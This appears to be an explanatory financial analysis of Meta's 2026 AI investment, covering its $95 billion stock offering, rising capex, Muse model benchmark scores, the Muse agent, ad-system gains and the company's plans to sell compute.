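On October 26, Meta announced plans to sell up to $95 billion of stock, which Almazora (2026), in *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*, called the largest equity raise in the company's history. About $60 billion would come from the new non-voting shares, according to Hoffman (2026), in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*. Meta started with the other $35 billion. According to TechSpot's *Meta plans $95 billion stock offering to fuel AI spending* (2026), this consisted of $22.5 billion of Class A shares and $12.5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock, which investors must eventually exchange for ordinary shares.

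Some of the buyers may be Meta's own suppliers. *메타, AI 투자에 126조원 조달 추진⋯대규모 주식 발행* (정, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had agreed to buy, or were considering buying, a total of $5 billion of the common stock. Alphabet also needed outside money, despite having cloud customers, and had announced an $85 billion share sale in June.

Meta's shares closed 1.9% lower that day, at $630.56. At that price, selling $95 billion of stock would increase the number of shares by about 6%, so existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company.

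### Another fall, a year later

The biggest drop of that week had come four days earlier, and its timing helps explain it. Meta's shares rose when it published its results on October 21, at one point by more than 5% in after-hours trading. Investors already knew about the higher capex guidance, the negative free cash flow and the new class of stock. They also knew that a New Mexico judge had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over its handling of user data, because that news had come out hours before the results.

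The next day the shares fell 7%, and Meta lost more than $124 billion of market value. A filing that day showed that Meta had committed to spend about $825 billion on leases, computing power, hardware and cloud capacity, up from nearly $700 billion in July. Ingham also reported that Meta had warned its AI plans would require "hundreds of billions of dollars" of new funding. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) traced this warning to a proxy filing (a document companies send to shareholders before a vote) and described it more cautiously, as a potential need. Investors had seemed fairly comfortable with the 2026 budget the night before, so they were probably reacting to the longer-term spending.

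Part of the fall had little to do with Meta. The Nasdaq index fell 2.6%, Nvidia 4.4% and SpaceX 9.1%, and *Steep bill for AI buildout punishes Meta, other tech favourites* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) treated the day as a reaction to the cost of AI across the industry. But Meta again did worse than the big cloud companies. *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026) reported that Meta was down 3% that morning, when Alphabet was down 2% and Microsoft 0.4%. Moadel's explanation, which also fits October 2025, was that Meta had no outside customers to share the cost of its data centers, although by this time it was planning to sell compute.

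Moadel also reported that Meta had raised its forecast for total 2026 expenses to between $175 billion and $179 billion. This is about 50% more than it expected to spend in 2025, or about 40% more excluding the 2026 legal charges.

Meta's capex will probably rise again in 2027. According to Otto's figures, analysts expected technology companies' combined capex to grow from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027, and Li had said in July that Meta would get as much capacity as it could in both years. If Meta kept spending at the rate its guidance implied for the last quarter of 2026, its 2027 capex would be roughly $200 billion to $240 billion. However, that quarter was unusually expensive, and large equipment deliveries could make it a poor guide to the following year.

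## What has the extra compute been used for?

Meta does not publish how it divides its compute, so investors must infer it from what the company releases and sells. Zuckerberg gave the best description on the July 2026 earnings call, where he said, according to Meta's transcript, that "a substantial amount" went to training models and the rest to the core business, new consumer products and services for other companies. He had named much the same uses in October 2025. In October 2026, Cheeky Pint described Meta's AI infrastructure as passing five gigawatts, five times the planned size of Prometheus.

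### Frontier models

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after Zuckerberg announced the lab. Meta kept the model's weights private, though it had released Llama's. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many tests into one "Intelligence Index", ranked Muse Spark fourth, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (*Muse Spark*, 2026).

Meta then released three updates by early September, and on October 12 it released Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model". Developers can pay to use Muse Wonder through an API, but Meta offers a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, only to subscribers of its coding tool, Muse Code.

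The table shows how Meta's models scored on the index. The later figures come from Artificial Analysis (*Muse Spark 1.1*, *Muse Spark 1.3* and *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, all 2026) and Chen (*Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Models ahead of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 |
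| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Several, led by Claude Fable 5 at 60 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 (partners only) | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 |
| November | Muse Wonder | 44 | Several, including Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 |

The rows can't be compared with each other because Artificial Analysis kept changing its tests. For example, it scored the original Muse Spark at 52 in April but at 43 in July. The distance to the leaders is what matters, and Meta came close to them in September and early October but then fell back.

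The fall came with a new version of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on October 27. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. Anthropic and OpenAI models held the first five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Muse Wonder scored 44, two points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. Muse Wonder Full presumably did better, but it cannot have scored more than 50. It did come first in one of the nine tests, a knowledge-work test called GDP.pdf that makes up 5% of the index.

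Meta may have tuned its models for the older tests, a concern that also came up with Llama 4. About 60% of the new index relies on private questions or answers, which are harder to prepare for. But the new version also added hard tests of coding and scientific work, and Meta's models may be weaker at those. Kimi also lost ground to the leaders.

Meta did better on other tests. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the testing firm Vals ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks and near the top on several other benchmarks. Zuckerberg's claim to have reached the frontier therefore seems fair for some tasks but a bit overstated overall. Muse Wonder was also expensive for its performance, at $6.95 per task on the index, compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra and $1.27 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55.

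On the October 21 call, Zuckerberg said that he believed continued scaling would lead to superintelligence and that Meta was already developing models larger than Muse Wonder, according to an abridged, AI-assisted Chinese translation in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). A year earlier, he had only described how other people's forecasts differed. The translated remarks don't say when superintelligence would arrive or define it, so the new claim is about as hard to test as the old one.

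Meta's own models improved quickly, but they are weak evidence that extra compute was the reason. Muse Spark gained about eight points between July and September, probably too fast for larger training runs to explain the whole gain. Better training methods may have mattered as much as compute.

### The Muse agent

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that shares its name with the models, in the United States on September 8. People can ask it to shop, plan a trip or deal with their email and calendar. According to figures cited by Witman, it had 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks and became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by October 21.

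Riley reported that Meta has not launched Muse worldwide because it takes so much compute to run. Zuckerberg expects to make it more than 10 times as cost-efficient over the next year.

According to 东方财富网, Zuckerberg said Meta was building enough capacity over the next few years to serve more than a billion Muse users, 100 times the number of accounts in October. If each person used Muse as much as people do now, Meta would still need 10 times as much compute for it after a tenfold gain in efficiency. So Zuckerberg has a plausible use for a lot of new servers, provided that people outside North America want Muse too.

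One way to reach the tenfold target is to send most requests to smaller models. Zuckerberg said in July that simpler models should handle "the vast majority of prompts". In November, Meta released Muse Ember, which scored 36 on the index at $0.14 per task, about a fiftieth of what Muse Wonder cost. If Muse handled every request with Muse Wonder, moving about 92% of the work to a model as cheap as Ember would cut the cost by 90%. This estimate is rough, because API prices are not Meta's own costs and Muse may already use cheaper models for easy requests. If it does, the remaining savings would have to come from better software and chips.

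It is less clear whether Muse will earn enough to pay for the compute. Basic use is free, and heavier users pay $20 or $100 a month. Meta also plans to charge merchants a commission when Muse brings them a sale. Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps do, according to Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. That is ambitious, since the apps bring in several hundred dollars a year from each American user.

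Early shopping figures are encouraging. About a quarter of account holders use Muse on a given day, more than a quarter of users shop with it, and the average order is over $200, 东方财富网 reported. If someone placed one $200 order a month and Meta kept 5% (a guess), Meta would earn $120 a year from that person. It would need several such orders a month, or a subscription as well, to match what it earns from an American through its apps. Many of the billion people Zuckerberg hopes to reach live in poorer countries and would probably spend less.

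Muse does lack the compute to meet demand, but most people use it for free. Almost any popular free service that is expensive to run could use more servers than its owner can provide.

### Ads and recommendations

Meta's revenue, still nearly all from ads, grew 28% in the second quarter of 2026 and 26% in the third. Li told analysts in July that new models of users' interests, combined with the large ad model GEM, had increased ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions by 15.7%. These gains are much larger than those she reported in October 2025, when 3% was a good result for a single system.

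Recommendations improved as well. Time spent on Instagram grew by more than 10% over the year to the second quarter, and video time on Facebook grew by 9%. Meta's largest single improvement to Reels ranking increased the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Instagram has 2 billion daily users, so even that small percentage adds many sessions.

Some of this work uses the same kind of model as a chatbot. A large language model now identifies the topic and tone of every public Reel and Feed post on Instagram. In the second quarter, Meta began using Muse models to classify and summarize videos. Meta also introduced an ad system that uses language models to predict the best ad for a person, instead of scoring every possible ad separately as the old approach did. By October, Meta was testing whether Muse Wonder could improve the ad and recommendation systems on its own, according to 东方财富网.

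This supports one of Zuckerberg's more important claims from 2025, that the core business could take over compute bought for frontier models. The overlap between the two was growing, and Meta could probably move chips between them more easily than a year earlier.

But none of these figures shows what Meta earned on the last dollar it spent. Suppose Meta adds $10 billion of servers to its ads business and they earn an extra $2.5 billion a year before depreciation. If the servers last five and a half years, depreciation is about $1.8 billion a year, so the purchase looks profitable. But if the first $5 billion of servers earned $2 billion of that and the second $5 billion earned only $500 million, the second half lost money, because its depreciation is about $900 million a year. Meta would have been better off buying half as many servers, but investors couldn't tell that from the total.

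The 15.7% figure has other problems. A conversion is worth money to the advertiser, but Meta earns more only if advertisers raise bids or budgets in response. The gain also came from several changes at once, including new ways of using data about what people do in the apps, so Meta might have achieved some of it with the servers it already had.

Revenue growth is an even less precise measure. Li credited part of the second-quarter increase in ad prices to a better economy and exchange rates, and part of the increase in the number of ads to changes in how many Meta showed. Revenue grew by 26% in the third quarter of 2025, before most of the new spending, and by the same rate a year later, after capex had nearly doubled. That does not look like a large return on the extra compute. But 26% growth is harder to sustain as revenue rises. Meta added $13.4 billion of quarterly revenue over the year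 to the third quarter of 2026, up from nearly $11 billion the year before, and growth might have slowed without the investment.

Meta could estimate how much extra compute adds to ad revenue by running the same ad model with more compute for some users than for others and comparing the revenue. It probably runs tests like this already. Investors would learn more from even one published result than from the growth figures.

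### Selling to outsiders

In May 2026, Zuckerberg raised with shareholders the idea of selling compute, and in July the press reported that Meta was planning a cloud business. He said that by then outsiders were offering Meta more for its compute than it had paid.

Zuckerberg was not eager to accept these offers. On the July call he predicted much higher margins from "selling intelligence", meaning access to Meta's models and agents, and thought it would be foolish to sell all the compute for a short-term profit. Meta was already selling Muse Spark through an API, and more than a million businesses a week were using its agents to talk to customers or complete sales. By October it had put these services into an enterprise platform run by CJ Desai. According to 东方财富网, Zuckerberg reasoned that training a model is a large fixed cost, so once Meta has a good one it should sell as much high-margin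 use of it as possible.

Meta's apps brought in $1.1 billion from sources other than ads in the third quarter, under 2% of the company's total revenue. Most of that came from paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions, and any sales of raw compute by then were too small to stand out.

The premium supports Zuckerberg's argument, but it was only an offer, and Meta did not say whether it was over the company's full cost, including financing and running the servers. High prices during a shortage are also weak evidence of prices in 2029, when Meta will still own many of the same chips.

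The offers raise the standard for Meta's own projects too. If an outsider would pay $1.30 for compute that cost Meta $1, an internal project that earns $1.10 leaves Meta 20 cents worse off than selling the compute would. By turning down offers, Zuckerberg was betting that training models and running Muse would eventually be worth more than outsiders would pay. He may well be right, but if Meta says every use of compute is valuable, it should be able to identify which uses are worth more than the market price.

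### Did Meta build too much?

In October 2025, Zuckerberg said Meta could sell compute to outsiders if it had a surplus. So when Meta later talked about selling compute, investors had reason to wonder whether it had more than it needed.

Most of the evidence suggests that Meta was short of compute. While it considered selling its own cloud capacity, it was buying capacity from other companies, and those purchases were one reason its costs rose in both the second and third quarters. It was also spending more on "third-party AI token costs", the cost of using other companies' models. Muse was limited to North America by a lack of compute. Li said in July that even the core business had "numerous ROI positive places" to use more compute.

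Doug Anmuth of JP Morgan asked on the July call why Meta would buy and sell compute at the same time. He suggested that the reason might be timing, or the use of different chips for training and running models. Zuckerberg did not take up either suggestion, but replied that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand" and that Meta had to balance making money now against building things for later.

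Anmuth's suggestions still seem sensible. A company can be short of compute overall and still have a cluster that sits partly idle between training runs, or chips that suit a customer better than they suit its own models. Meta has not published how busy its servers are, which would be the most direct evidence of whether it has overbuilt.

Another likely reason for selling was money. Meta's free cash flow had fallen to $784 million in the second quarter, and Li said that being flexible about outside sales would "help us fund our buildout more efficiently". Meta may therefore have been selling compute it would have liked to keep, in order to buy more. On balance, Meta looked short of compute at mid-2026 prices and short of cash to buy as much as it wanted, but it was impossible to tell whether it had overbuilt for the prices and demand of later years.

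### The plan for 2028

Li responded to that uncertainty with the plan to get as much capacity as possible in 2026 and 2027 but put off server decisions for 2028 and beyond.

When Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked whether the push for 2026 and 2027 reflected demand or supply, Li said Meta was short of capacity and expected to remain so for the foreseeable future. She added that nobody knew how hard it would be to build more later, because the industry's suppliers also had to expand. (On the call she said Meta was "demand constrained". The transcript changes "demand" to "supply", with a footnote.) She also thought that capacity available soon was generally worth more than capacity available later.

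The plan works a bit like buying an option. Meta pays early for land, power and buildings, which take years to arrange and remain useful for a long time. If demand for AI is strong in 2028, Meta can quickly fill the buildings with servers. If demand is weak, it will have some expensive empty buildings but won't have paid for the servers. Li said that by then "we'll have turned over a lot of cards". Meta was also developing its own chips, which could give it more bargaining power with suppliers.

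This is more cautious than Zuckerberg's talk of front-loading suggests, but only for the later years. Servers that Meta installs at the end of 2027 will add to its depreciation until mid-2033, whatever it decides about 2028.
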